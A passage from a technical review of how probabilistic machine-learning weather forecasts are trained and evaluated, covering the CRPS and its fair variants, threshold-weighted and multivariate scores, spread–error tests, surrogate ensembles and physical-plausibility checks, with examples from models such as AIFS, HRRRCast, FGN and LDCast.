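Since the CRPS is lowest, on average, for the true distribution, it can also serve as a training loss. ECMWF used it this way for the global model described in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). At each training step, copies of the same network start from the same weather state with different noise, forecast six hours ahead, and are scored together against ERA5. ECMWF used four members per event at about 1° resolution and two at about 0.25°. With so few members, the ordinary CRPS would have strongly favoured too little spread.

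The fair CRPS has a weakness as a training loss. If all members but one equal the observation, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues note that this becomes more likely when a network trains with low numerical precision, which rounds nearby values to the same number. Their *almost-fair* CRPS mixes the two estimates:

almost-fair CRPS = 0.95 · fair CRPS + 0.05 · ordinary CRPS

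The small ordinary part pulls the stray member back, but it also makes the best-scoring spread slightly too small. Under the same bell curves as before, that spread is 95% of the correct value with two members and 98% with four.

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from a new model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. The new model's forecasts scored 5–20% better for most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere. Rain forecasts from its finer version were better for about the first eight days but worse towards day 15, which Lang and colleagues attribute to its ensemble's smaller spread.

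Outside the tropics, however, the new model had too much spread for several quantities, most visibly the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. The likely cause is how ECMWF ran the model, not the loss. In training, all members started from the same state, so the network learned to use its noise to cover some of the uncertainty in that state. The forecasts instead started from perturbed states designed for the physics-based ensemble, which added that uncertainty again. In early tests, changing the perturbations improved the match between spread and error. A proper training score therefore gives the right spread only if the forecasts run under the same conditions as the training.

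ECMWF put the model into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It replaced the model with version 2 on 12 May 2026 and changed the training loss from the plain almost-fair CRPS to a multi-scale loss, which scores large and small features separately (ECMWF, 2026). Version 2 produces 51 members four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*, 2026).

### Score training against diffusion in HRRRCast

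HRRRCast is an experimental system from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that imitates the agency's 3-km weather model, HRRR. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) directly compares HRRRCast's diffusion ensemble with a separate model trained on the almost-fair CRPS, using two members in training and ten in the test.

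The CRPS-trained ensemble had a spread–error ratio closer to 1 than the diffusion ensemble's for most quantities and lead times. The diffusion ensemble was consistently underdispersed, and the CRPS-trained ensemble was also underdispersed for hourly rain and radar reflectivity, the quantities that matter most for storms.

Some of this shortfall may come from the method. Carpenter and colleagues define the ratio as spread divided by error and don't mention correcting for ensemble size. Without that correction, a perfect ten-member ensemble would score about 0.95. The almost-fair loss with two members also favours a spread about 5% too small. But these effects should apply to every quantity, so they can't explain why rain and reflectivity did worse than the rest. Carpenter and colleagues attribute that to the difficulty of calibrating rare, intense events.

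The noise input may also be too simple. The CRPS-trained model draws only 32 random numbers for each forecast map of the contiguous United States, where many storms can develop independently on the same day. Wiese and colleagues suspect that models of this design cover too few outcomes because a single noise vector must account for all the uncertainty. Retraining with more random numbers, or with noise that varies by location, would test this.

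Carpenter and colleagues kept the diffusion model despite its poorer spread because it produced sharper and more coherent storms. The CRPS at single points doesn't measure how sharp or coherent the storms are.

### Judging a model by its training score

A good CRPS on unseen events is a real achievement even for a model trained on it, because the CRPS is a proper score, which no forecast can use to beat the true distribution in the long run. A common objection to such results is that training on a score gives a model an unfair advantage when the same score ranks the models. This objection is strongest for scores that aren't proper, such as the CSI, which rose while AlignPre's ensemble collapsed.

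But no real model matches the true distribution exactly, and the training score determines which errors remain. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) compares two trained versions of AIFS-CRPS that had almost identical fair CRPS on forecasts for 2019. Yet the version trained on the plain point-by-point score had too much small-scale variation, visible as wiggly contour lines on its maps. The next section explains why the score did not detect this.

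Training on the score also affects comparisons between families of models. The nowcasting model of Wiese and colleagues is trained on a mixture of CRPS and squared error, with more weight on CRPS when the maps are noisier. When it beats conventional diffusion models on CRPS, some of the gain may come from the loss rather than the rest of the design. Better probabilities are useful whatever their source, but tests that none of the models were trained on are more informative for comparing designs.

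A large error in spread can have little effect on the CRPS, even for models trained with other losses. For normal distributions with an unbiased mean and a large ensemble, a spread 20% too small raises the CRPS by only 1%, and a spread 50% too small raises it by 8%. A model with half the spread it needs can therefore get a better CRPS than a model with the correct spread if the error of its mean is 9% smaller.

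Carpenter and colleagues found something similar when they compared HRRRCast with HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physics-based models. They scored three-hour rainfall forecasts from late July to early October 2026. HRRRCast's error was 9% lower on average, and its CRPS was better. However, its spread was far smaller than its error, while HREF had too much spread.

Results were more mixed for probabilities at separate thresholds. For rain above 0.6 mm, HREF was better calibrated, and its Brier score was slightly better from 12 to 18 hours ahead. For rain above 25 mm, HRRRCast had the better Brier score at every lead time. Rain that heavy fell in only about 16% of the cases where HREF gave its highest probabilities, compared with 39% for HRRRCast. A forecaster who issues heavy-rain warnings would prefer HRRRCast, although its ensemble as a whole is much too narrow.

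The choice of reference data also affects the scores. Lang and colleagues scored a finer and a coarser version of AIFS-CRPS on wind and temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up). The finer version seemed worse than the coarser one against ECMWF's own analyses, which are similar to the data the models trained on, but was much better against weather-balloon measurements. Evaluating a score-trained model therefore requires at least a test of spread, a reliability diagram for the thresholds that users care about, and observations from outside its training data.

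### Rare events and the forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts of extreme rain only on the days when it fell favors forecasters who overstate the risk. Suppose the chance is 10% every day, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 90%. The second will score better on the days with extreme rain, even though the first gives the correct probability.

| Days scored | Brier score of the 10% forecast | Brier score of the 90% forecast |
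|---|---|---|
| Only days with extreme rain | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All days | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The exaggerated forecast looks nearly perfect on the selected days because the test left out every day on which it gave a false alarm. Similarly, a forecaster whom the public judges only after disasters does best by always predicting one. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*, which is also the title of a 2017 paper by Lerch and colleagues.

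The Brier score and the CRPS are proper, but both become improper when cases are chosen by their outcome. In an example from Ferro's 2017 lecture, forecasts with a deliberate bias scored better than the originals when only observations above a high threshold counted. For the same reason, StormDiT's test on the most intense events may favour models that predict too much rain.

One remedy is to keep all the cases but score only the part of each forecast that concerns extreme values. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen value u. A tester can calculate it by raising every member and observation below u to u, then applying the usual CRPS formula.

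With u = 5 mm per hour, the members 0, 2, 4 and 6 become 5, 5, 5 and 6, and an observation of 3 becomes 5. The score is 0.06, a small penalty for the one member that predicted more than 5. If the observation is 9 instead, the score is 3.56, because the ensemble gave too little probability to such heavy rain. A model that always predicts extremes gets a penalty on every ordinary day. In Ferro's example, the unbiased forecasts scored best at every threshold under the threshold-weighted score.

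The drawback is that fewer cases help distinguish the models. On most days neither the members nor the observation exceeds u, so every model scores zero, and the ranking can depend on a few storms. The tester should choose u before seeing the results and give error bars based on whole storms or blocks of days.

Small ensembles cause a further problem for rare events. If an event has the same chance q on every occasion and each of K members shows it with probability p, the expected ordinary Brier score is

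q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/K

The last term arises because the number of members is finite. If q is 1/(2K) or less, the score is lowest at p = 0. As Ferro points out, with 50 members and a 1% event, a model that never predicts the event therefore gets the best ordinary Brier score. With ten members, the same is true for any event with a probability of 5% or less. The fair Brier score subtracts f(1 − f)/(K − 1) from the ordinary score, where f is the share of members showing the event, and is lowest at p = q.

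### Skill scores and a severe-weather GAN

Brier scores also shrink as events become rarer. Always forecasting the long-run frequency gives 0.21 for an event that happens 30% of the time and 0.0099 for one that happens 1% of the time, without any skill in either case. The *Brier skill score* compares a forecast with such a reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

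The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference and negative for a worse one. In the July example, with the constant 3% forecast as the reference, the calibrated radar forecast has a skill score of 0.28 and the overconfident one has 0.14.

A skill score depends on the reference forecast. Suppose severe storms occur on 20% of days in one half of a country and never in the other. If the reference is a constant 10% for the whole country, a forecaster who always gives 20% in the first half and 0% in the second gets a skill score of 0.11 without using any information about the day's weather. A reference that varies by place, season and hour prevents this.

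Sha, Sobash and Gagne (2023), in *Generative ensemble deep learning severe weather prediction from a deterministic convection-allowing model*, used the skill score to test an early application of GANs to severe weather, meant to produce probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind from a single HRRR run. Two conditional GANs produced alternative versions of ten forecast fields, such as radar reflectivity and temperature. They left five other fields, including rainfall and updraft rotation, unchanged to prevent unrealistic storms. A second type of network turned each version into a probability of severe weather within four hours in each 80-km grid cell.

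On forecasts for 2021, the Brier skill score was up to 20% higher than that of other neural networks that used the single HRRR forecast directly. If this is a relative increase, the Brier score itself changed much less. For example, raising the skill score from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers the Brier score by about 2%.

Sha and colleagues also found that the system was overconfident, though its spread helped to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. A system can be more skillful and still be overconfident, as in the July example. The GANs' training may have contributed to the overconfidence. Their target was the original HRRR forecast, not the weather that followed, so the training didn't match the spread among the generated versions to HRRR's usual errors. Their loss also penalized the absolute error of each generated field, which discourages spread. The second network learned from storm reports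 and could correct some of this, but forecasters would still need a reliability diagram before using the probabilities for warnings.

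## Scores for whole maps

A forecaster who needs the total rain over a river basin must know whether the members that predict rain in one part of the basin also predict it in others. The scores in the previous section can't show this because each one uses the values at a single place.

### What shuffling hides

Suppose two neighbouring valleys, A and B, feed the same river and always get the same amount of rain. The four members of one ensemble forecast 0, 2, 4 and 6 mm, and each member forecasts the same amount for both valleys. A second ensemble is identical except that valley B's values are shuffled among the members.

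| Member | Valley A | Valley B | Total | Valley B, shuffled | Total after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 8 |

Each valley has the same four values in both ensembles, so shuffling doesn't change any CRPS, rank histogram, reliability diagram or spread–error ratio for a single valley, whatever rain falls. But shuffling lowers the forecast chance of a 12 mm total from 25% to zero.

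In a large ensemble, the variance of the total is

variance of A + variance of B + 2 · covariance of A and B

If the rain in each valley has a variance of σ² and both valleys always get the same amount, the covariance is also σ² and the total has a variance of 4σ². Shuffling removes the covariance and leaves 2σ², so the standard deviation of the total is 29% too small. Suppose the rain in each valley follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 mm and a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the river floods when the total exceeds 16 mm. The true chance of a flood is 6.7%, but the shuffled ensemble gives 1.7%.

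The error grows with the number of places. If n places always have the same rainfall, with variance σ² at each, shuffling cuts the variance of the total from n²σ² to nσ², so the total over 400 pixels would have a spread 20 times too small. Real rain is less strongly correlated, but real models do have this fault. When Ravuri and colleagues tested a network that samples the rain in each grid cell separately, it matched the other models at single cells but did worse on area averages.

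### Area averages and maxima

The *pooled CRPS* applies the usual formula to areas instead of points. The tester averages the rain over a box in each member and in the observation, then scores the averages:

pooled CRPS = average of |Aᵢ − A| − ½ · average of |Aᵢ − Aⱼ|

Here Aᵢ is the box average in member i and A is the observed one. Repeating this with boxes of different sizes shows the scales at which a model does well. Using the highest value in each box instead of the average tests the forecast of the heaviest rain. In the two valleys, the members' maxima average 3 mm before shuffling and 4.5 mm after, so the shuffled ensemble's peaks are too high, in addition to its totals varying too little.

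The method is sound because a proper score stays proper when the tester first applies the same calculation to the forecast and the observation, and a sum of proper scores is also proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) uses these two rules to build scores for particular features of a map. Each score can't detect differences that its calculation discards. For example, one intense shower and widespread drizzle with the same total have the same box average, so it makes sense to score the maximum too.

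Like the ordinary CRPS, the pooled CRPS responds weakly to a wrong spread. With bell curves and a large ensemble, shuffling the two valleys makes the CRPS of the total only 2.5% worse, while shuffling 400 perfectly correlated pixels makes it 37% worse. The spread–error ratio of the total shows the fault more clearly, falling to 0.71 even for two valleys. The same check on area averages revealed the missing regional spread in the West African GAN.

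### The energy score

The *energy score* extends the CRPS to a whole map by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two maps:

energy score = average of ‖xᵢ − y‖ − ½ · average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The distance ‖a − b‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all points. If 3 mm falls in both valleys, the CRPS is 0.75 mm in each valley for both ensembles, but the energy score is 1.06 mm for the original ensemble and 1.25 mm for the shuffled one. For small ensembles, the energy score needs the same fair correction as the CRPS.

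The energy score is strictly proper, but a wrong distribution may still score almost as well as the true one. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated how much wrong correlations raise the expected score when all the variables follow bell curves. Treating two perfectly correlated variables as independent, as the shuffled ensemble does, raises it by only 7.4%. Even with hundreds of variables, the increase stays below 15%. If the true correlation between two variables is 0.8 and the forecast has 0.4, the increase is less than 2%.

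Errors in the mean affected the score far more than errors in the correlations, so a slightly better forecast of average rainfall could outweigh badly wrong correlations. Pinson and Tastu also found that the score rises faster when the forecast correlation is too high than when it is too low. A forecaster who is unsure of the correlation therefore has little reason to assume anything other than independence.

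### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the *variogram score* in 2015 to test the links between places directly. It uses the difference in rainfall between each pair of places:

variogram score = Σ wᵢⱼ · (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − average over members of |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p)²

In this formula, i and j are places, not members. The tester chooses the weights wᵢⱼ and the power p, which is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. In the original ensemble, the valleys have equal values in every member, as they do in the observations, so the score is 0. In the shuffled ensemble, they differ by 4, 2, 2 and 4 mm. With p = 0.5 and a weight of 1, the square roots of these differences average 1.71, and the score is 1.71², or about 2.9.

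Adding 10 mm to the forecast everywhere wouldn't change these differences, so the score can't detect a bias shared by all places. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only one average for each pair, and different distributions can have the same average. It therefore needs to accompany the CRPS.

The amount of computation is also a problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of places. A full British radar map has almost two million cells, or about 1.9 trillion pairs. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) calls the calculation intractable even for 300 solar power series with 48 time steps and 200 members. A tester can reduce the computation by coarsening the map first or by setting the weights of distant pairs to zero.

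### Can the energy score detect wrong correlations?

Many researchers came to distrust the energy score after Pinson and Tastu's result. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) repeated the test and got the same small percentages, but argued that the difference between two forecasts' scores should be compared with its random variation from event to event instead of being expressed as a percentage. They did this with the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

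For two uncorrelated variables, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was 0.4 or higher. The variogram score with p = 1 reached that level only at a forecast correlation of 0.6. By this measure the energy score was more sensitive, although wrong correlations usually changed the variogram score by a larger percentage.

Another of their tests resembles the earlier example of a shower in one of ten boxes. A peak always occurs at exactly one of three places, but one forecast gives each place an independent one-in-three chance. The probability is correct at each place, yet 30% of the forecast's members have no peak and 4% have three. The energy score distinguished the true model from this forecast and six other wrong ones, but the variogram score could not distinguish it from at least one of them.

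These results are less reassuring for weather forecasts, because Ziel and Berk used 512 events and 16,384 members in the correlation test. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of independent events, so with 26 independent weeks, as in the DGMR study, a value of 4 would shrink to about 0.9, indistinguishable from chance. In the test with peaks, the energy score needed far more than 16 members to detect most of the wrong forecasts, and may have needed more than 16,384 in the hardest cases. This may be partly because they estimated the score by comparing each member with only one other, to save time. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32 members.

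In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion using more realistic distributions. They fitted eight models to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, with eight variables in each data set. They treated each model in turn as the truth and checked how well the scores separated it from the others. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall, ahead of the energy score and the variogram scores with p = 1 and p = 2.

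In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested five common scores on 19 kinds of error. They varied the number of variables, events and members, and measured how often each score detected the error. Although all five scores are proper, they generally failed to detect some basic errors.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The energy score can detect wrong correlations if there are enough events and members, but few rainfall studies have enough of either. Recent work uses both scores. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026), a study of weather-station forecasts, uses the energy score as its main measure but describes the variogram score as more sensitive to wrong dependence. A rainfall study should also report both scores,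 with error bars based on independent events, because a 2% difference in the energy score may matter more than a 20% difference in the variogram score.

### The fractions skill score

The *fractions skill score* (FSS) makes allowance for small displacements. Around each grid cell, the tester finds the fraction o of neighbouring cells where the observed rain exceeds a threshold. For an ensemble, the forecast fraction f is the same fraction averaged over all members. Summing over all the neighbourhoods gives

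FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. In the ten-box example, a forecast that places the shower one box away from its true position scores 0 if each box counts separately, 0.67 with neighbourhoods of three boxes and 0.80 with neighbourhoods of five. The score therefore reduces the double penalty found in single-cell scores.

This version of the FSS uses neighbourhoods but can't detect shuffling, because the fraction f depends only on the share of members above the threshold at each cell, which shuffling doesn't change. The score measures whether the ensemble puts heavy rain in roughly the right area, but not whether different places get heavy rain in the same members.

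The FSS is also not a proper score. Suppose every cell has a 25% chance of heavy rain. With single-cell neighbourhoods, forecasting 25% everywhere gives an FSS of 0.40 over many events, but forecasting 50% gives a better score of 0.50. The best-scoring forecast is the square root of the average of o², which is always at least as high as the true probability. With neighbourhoods of 25 independent cells, the best-scoring forecast is only 26%, so the problem is mild for large neighbourhoods unless the rain within them is strongly correlated.

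### Rank histograms for whole maps

A tester can rank any number r calculated from a map, such as the area above a threshold, in the same way as a river basin's total rain. The rank of the observed map y is

1 + number of members with r(xᵢ) < r(y)

Statisticians call r a *pre-rank function*. If the values follow a bell curve and the shuffled ensemble is large, the observed total for the two valleys falls in the lowest fifth of the members' totals in 28% of cases and in the highest fifth in another 28%, instead of 20% each. If r is the size of the difference between the valleys, the fault is unmistakable, because the observed difference is always 0 and so always ranks lowest.

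The function must treat the observation and the members alike. For example, r could be a map's distance from the average map, but that average must include the observation. Otherwise the observation would tend to be farther from the average than the members are, even in a perfect ensemble. A flat histogram shows only that the chosen feature is calibrated, so testing a map properly takes several functions.

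The table compares the measures for the two valleys, again with bell curves and a very large ensemble.

| Measure | Effect of shuffling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in each valley | None | Ignores links between places |
| CRPS of the total | 2.5% worse | Ignores patterns within the area |
| Energy score | 7.4% worse | Needs many events and members to detect wrong correlations |
| Variogram score | Rises from 0 | Ignores a bias shared by all places |
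| FSS | None | Ignores which places are wet together, and is not proper |
| Rank histogram of the total | 28% in each outer fifth instead of 20% | Ignores everything except the total |

### Coherent maps from local training

Shuffling also leaves a model's training loss unchanged if the loss is the CRPS at single places, so a model trained this way could produce incoherent maps without penalty. FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, was trained only on this loss, yet its global maps are largely coherent. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared 56-member ensembles from FGN and GenCast on the weather of 2023.

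FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's at single points. For boxes from 120 to 3,828 km across, it was 8.7% better on averages and 7.5% better on maxima. Some of this gain over areas reflects more accurate forecasts at each point. But if FGN's correlations between locations had been much worse than GenCast's, its advantage should have shrunk over large areas. FGN also did 4.8% better on wind speed, calculated from separate forecasts of the east–west and north–south wind.

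Alet and colleagues think FGN's maps are coherent because of how it uses noise. Each forecast step draws only 32 random numbers, which enter the network's layers in the same way at every location, while the output has 87 million values. The network therefore can't easily give neighbouring points unrelated variations. They speculate that the easiest way to get a good CRPS everywhere is to learn how places vary together. Using several trained networks and training over several forecast steps don't explain the coherence, because a smaller version without either still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

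This design gives no guarantee, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge. Some of FGN's humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh, possibly because 32 numbers constrain the maps too much. The evidence for rain is also limited, because the team lacked trustworthy observations and left rain out of its main results. HRRRCast's CRPS-trained model also draws 32 numbers, and its storms were less coherent than those of the diffusion version. FGN's success with global weather may therefore not carry over to thunderstorms at 3 km resolution.

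Point-by-point training is especially poor at constraining small-scale variation. Suppose the forecast wind at each point has a spread of 2 metres per second, and the difference between neighbouring points has a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding independent noise of 0.2 at every point raises the spread by only 0.5%, which hardly affects the CRPS. But it raises the standard deviation of the differences between neighbours to 0.35, enough to make contour lines visibly wiggly. This is how two versions of AIFS-CRPS could have almost the same score even though one had far too much small-scale variation.

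*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the opposite error, a tendency for CRPS-trained models to have too little fine-scale variation. To correct this, it adds a CRPS term for the strength of the variation at different spatial scales. With this term, the model trained stably on high-dimensional noise, so CRPS training can give usable results without limiting the noise to a small set of random numbers.

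### LDCast and STEPS over Belgium

An ensemble can have the right amount of variation at every scale but in the wrong places. Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, tested whether this happens with LDCast and STEPS. LDCast is a diffusion model that compresses radar sequences, forecasts in the compressed form and converts the results back into maps. STEPS is the older extrapolation method described in the first section.

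The team chose ten convective events (scattered showers) and ten stratiform events (widespread, steady rain). For each event, both methods produced 50 members on a 320 by 320 km grid with 1-km cells. The team used a logarithmic scale for rain rates so that the heaviest rain did not dominate the results, and set everything below 0.1 mm per hour to the same dry value.

To compare spread with error at each scale, they calculated the power spectrum of each member's difference from the ensemble mean and averaged the spectra over the members. They divided the result by the power spectrum of the ensemble mean's error, after removing a small bias. The ratio was close to 1 at most scales above 5 km. LDCast had slightly too little spread, except at the largest scales in convective events, where it had too much. STEPS had too little spread early in stratiform events but improved with lead time. In convective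 events, its results varied with scale and lead time.

At scales below 5 km, both methods seemed to have too little spread, but radar noise contributes much of the observed variation there. Neither method could predict such small features anyway, since the error at scales below 5 to 10 km reached its maximum within five minutes.

STEPS members differed in only a few ways, which the spread–error ratio did not show. The differences between 50 members and their mean can form at most 49 independent patterns. In STEPS, about ten patterns dominated in convective events and about five in stratiform ones. Bonte and colleagues checked whether a few unusual members caused this, but found that members generally differed from the mean along the same few patterns. LDCast's variation was more evenly divided among its patterns.

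### Surrogates with random placement

Bonte and colleagues built *surrogate ensembles* to test whether the members varied in the right places. A surrogate keeps the ensemble mean, each member's rain intensities and, approximately, the amount of variation at each scale, but randomizes where the members differ from the mean. If the locations of those differences in the original ensemble help predict where the mean will be wrong, the original should score better than its surrogate.

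The method relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a map as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. For each member, the team randomly shuffled all the pixels and then repeated these steps 30 times:

1. Subtract the ensemble mean from the shuffled map.
2. Give each wave in this difference the amplitude it has in the original member's difference from the mean, but keep the shuffled map's phase.
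3. Add the ensemble mean back.
4. Replace the highest value with the original member's highest value, the second highest with its second highest, and so on.

The first test measured how much of the ensemble mean's error the members could reproduce. Let e be the error map and p the closest map to e that any weighted combination of the members' differences from the mean can form. The score is

cos γ = ‖p‖ / ‖e‖

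A score of 1 means that the members' differences contain the whole error pattern, and 0 means they contain none of it. A score of 0.6 means they can account for 36% of the squared error.

The surrogates scored almost the same as the original ensembles for both LDCast and STEPS. For both, the score rose with lead time, but this does not necessarily show growing skill. The members' variation also spread to larger scales, and only a few large patterns fit on a map, so random patterns can match the error more easily. For example, 49 random patterns would score about 0.02 if the error varied independently in all 102,400 pixels, but about 0.5 if it consisted of only 200 equally strong large-scale patterns.

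The surrogates again scored close to the original ensembles on the FSS, although a simpler surrogate showed that matching the rain intensities also mattered for this score. Within about 40 minutes, LDCast's score at small scales fell nearly to that of maps with completely shuffled pixels.

Bonte, Vannitsem and De Cruz (2026), in *Dynamical evaluation of the error representation in the generative AI nowcasting model*, conclude that the ensembles seem "accurate statistically but not dynamically". A forecaster could use the spread to judge the size and scale of the errors, but it would be little help in predicting where they would fall. Because the surrogates kept the ensemble mean, the test measured only what the members added to it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the nowcasts placed the rain at random.

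The team did not retrain LDCast on Belgian data, so a retrained version might do better. In the longer April version of the study, Bonte and colleagues defend this choice by saying that weather services will often use such models without retraining. They don't expect retraining to help greatly, since LDCast's developers found that its overall scores were not much worse outside its training region. With only twenty events, the variation between events could also hide a small advantage over the surrogates.

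The near-tie is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a perfect ensemble would do. Even 50 perfect members might capture little of the error in a map with so many possible patterns. The team could check this by treating one member as the observation and testing the other 49 against it. If those 49 beat their surrogates on this easier task, the test can detect whether an ensemble puts the variation in the right places, and the near-tie on real observations becomes much stronger evidence against the models.

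### Running the test on a GAN

Bonte and colleagues recommend testing other generative nowcasting models, and the method would work for a GAN without changes to the network. To test DGMR, a team would generate 50 members for each of several dozen storms outside the training data, using new noise for each member, and then build the surrogates separately at each lead time. Comparing the original and surrogate scores storm by storm would remove much of the variation in scores between easy and difficult storms.

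The team should compare spread with error first, because cos γ depends on the patterns of the members' differences, not their size. A nearly collapsed GAN could still score well with a spread 100 times too small. Counting the dominant patterns would show whether the noise produces many different futures or mostly stronger and weaker versions of the same one. The team should also repeat the test on several trained versions of the GAN, since retraining can change how the noise affects its forecasts.

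If the GAN clearly beat its surrogates, it would have learned something about where showers are likely to grow or die that its ensemble mean doesn't show. If it only tied with them, and running the test with one member as the observation showed that the test works, then adding random variations of the right strength and scale to the mean could score just as well. The GAN's individual maps might still be more realistic, but neither cos γ nor the FSS measures that.

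## Physical plausibility of each output

A tester has to examine a GAN's members one at a time to find out whether each map is realistic. A member is *physically plausible* if the atmosphere could have produced it after the observed past. Plausibility does not depend on what happened next, as accuracy does, or on how often things happen over many events, as calibration does.

### Plausible, accurate and calibrated

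In the ten-box example, a shower is equally likely in box 4 and box 5, so a member with the shower in box 5 is plausible even on days when the shower falls in box 4. A model that always puts the shower in box 5 produces only plausible members, but its probabilities are wrong. The mean map has the lowest expected squared error but is implausible because it shows rain in both boxes, which never happens.

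A tester should join each member to the observed maps that precede it before looking for sudden changes. Suppose a member were a copy of yesterday's radar recording. It would pass any test of a rain sequence on its own, because it is real weather. As a forecast for this afternoon, it would almost certainly be wrong, and usually implausible too, because the rain would jump from today's pattern to yesterday's between the last observed map and the first forecast map. Spectra and intensity counts use only the forecast maps, so they can't reveal such a jump.

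### Power spectrum and effective resolution

A map's power spectrum is the squared amplitude of its Fourier waves at each wavelength, averaged over all directions. Blurring weakens the short waves most.

Ravuri and colleagues measured blur in kilometres by comparing each model's spectrum with the spectra of radar maps averaged over larger squares. The size of the matching square is the model's *effective resolution*. Their U-Net, a conventional network that gives one map per event, had an effective resolution of 8 km at 30 minutes and 32 km at 90 minutes. Although it produced a value for every square kilometre, its 90-minute map varied no more than a radar map averaged over blocks of 1,024 pixels.

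A common summary of the spectrum is the error in decibels used in the section on stability:

√[average over scales of (10 · log₁₀(true power / forecast power))²]

An output with either half or twice the true power at every scale has a spectral error of 3 dB. In the New Zealand downscaling study, Rampal and colleagues report errors of 4.90 dB for a conventional network and 5.01 dB for one of the flow-matching models. The conventional network produced far too little fine detail, while the flow-matching model produced too much, so a tester also needs to plot the spectra to see whether the power is too low or too high.

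Very different maps can have the same spectrum, because the spectrum doesn't include the positions of the wave crests. For example, a map of 100 by 100 pixels that is dry except for one pixel of 100 mm per hour has equal power at every scale. A map of the same size filled with independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per hour, has the same spectrum on average. Adding noise could therefore hide the blur in a model's output.

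Averaging spectra over members can also hide faults. If half the members have 50% of the correct power and the other half have 150%, the average is correct. It is better to compute each member's spectrum and check whether it falls within the range for observed maps of similar weather.

### Intensities

The second test compares how often each rain rate occurs in the forecasts and in the observations. Rampal and colleagues sorted daily rainfall above 1 mm into bins 20 mm wide and applied the decibel formula to the counts, which gives rare heavy rain as much weight as common light rain. The conventional network produced too few values above about 50 mm per day, while the flow model with too much fine detail produced too many above 100 mm.

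The measure leaves out bins with fewer than ten true cases. This keeps chance from dominating the result, but it also leaves out amounts that the reference data never reach, so a tester should check the largest values separately. The British rainfall GAN described in the section on stability sometimes produced around 1,000 mm per hour at isolated points in extreme convection. It predicted the logarithm of the rain rate, so an overestimate of 1 multiplied the rain by about ten. Its developers capped the output at 500 mm per hour.

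### Rain cells and continuity in time

Counting pixels by intensity can't distinguish one compact storm of a hundred pixels above 10 mm per hour from a hundred isolated specks of the same intensity. A tester can instead treat each connected area above a threshold as a *cell* and compare the number and sizes of cells with those in radar maps. Matching cells that overlap from one map to the next also shows how long they last. For this comparison, the tester must cut the radar record to the length of the forecast, because a 90-minute forecast can't show that a storm lasts three hours.

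Case studies suggest that nowcasting GANs have trouble producing physically plausible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues examined a line of storms during a tornado outbreak in the eastern United States on 11 December 2021. The GAN they tested, DGMR, kept the fine detail but distorted the line and weakened the rain too fast. In a case from China with three groups of storms, DGMR could not predict the development of any of them two hours ahead, though its developers built it to forecast only 90 minutes ahead.

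*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), which presents a model called StormScope, compared its forecasts with those of a rival, NowcastNet, for two rotating storms near the Nebraska–Iowa border on 17 April 2025. NowcastNet scattered intense rain in a way that did not match the storms' structure, and it did the same in other severe cases. The comparison used the first member from each model, which is a good rule because it stops developers from picking the best-looking one.

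The motion equation in the first section can also be used to test plausibility. It splits every change in a rain map into movement and local growth or decay. If the growth term can take any value, every sequence satisfies the equation, even one in which a storm appears at full strength within five minutes. The tester therefore has to estimate the motion, calculate the remaining growth or decay, and compare its size with that in real radar sequences. Rain flickers if there is too much growth and decay, and only drifts if there is too little.

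### Physical balances

Global models predict wind, pressure, temperature and humidity together, so a tester can check whether the variables fit one another. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind a few kilometres up is close to *geostrophic balance*, in which the force from pressure differences offsets the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balanced wind speed is

v_g = (g / f) · (change in height of a pressure surface / distance)

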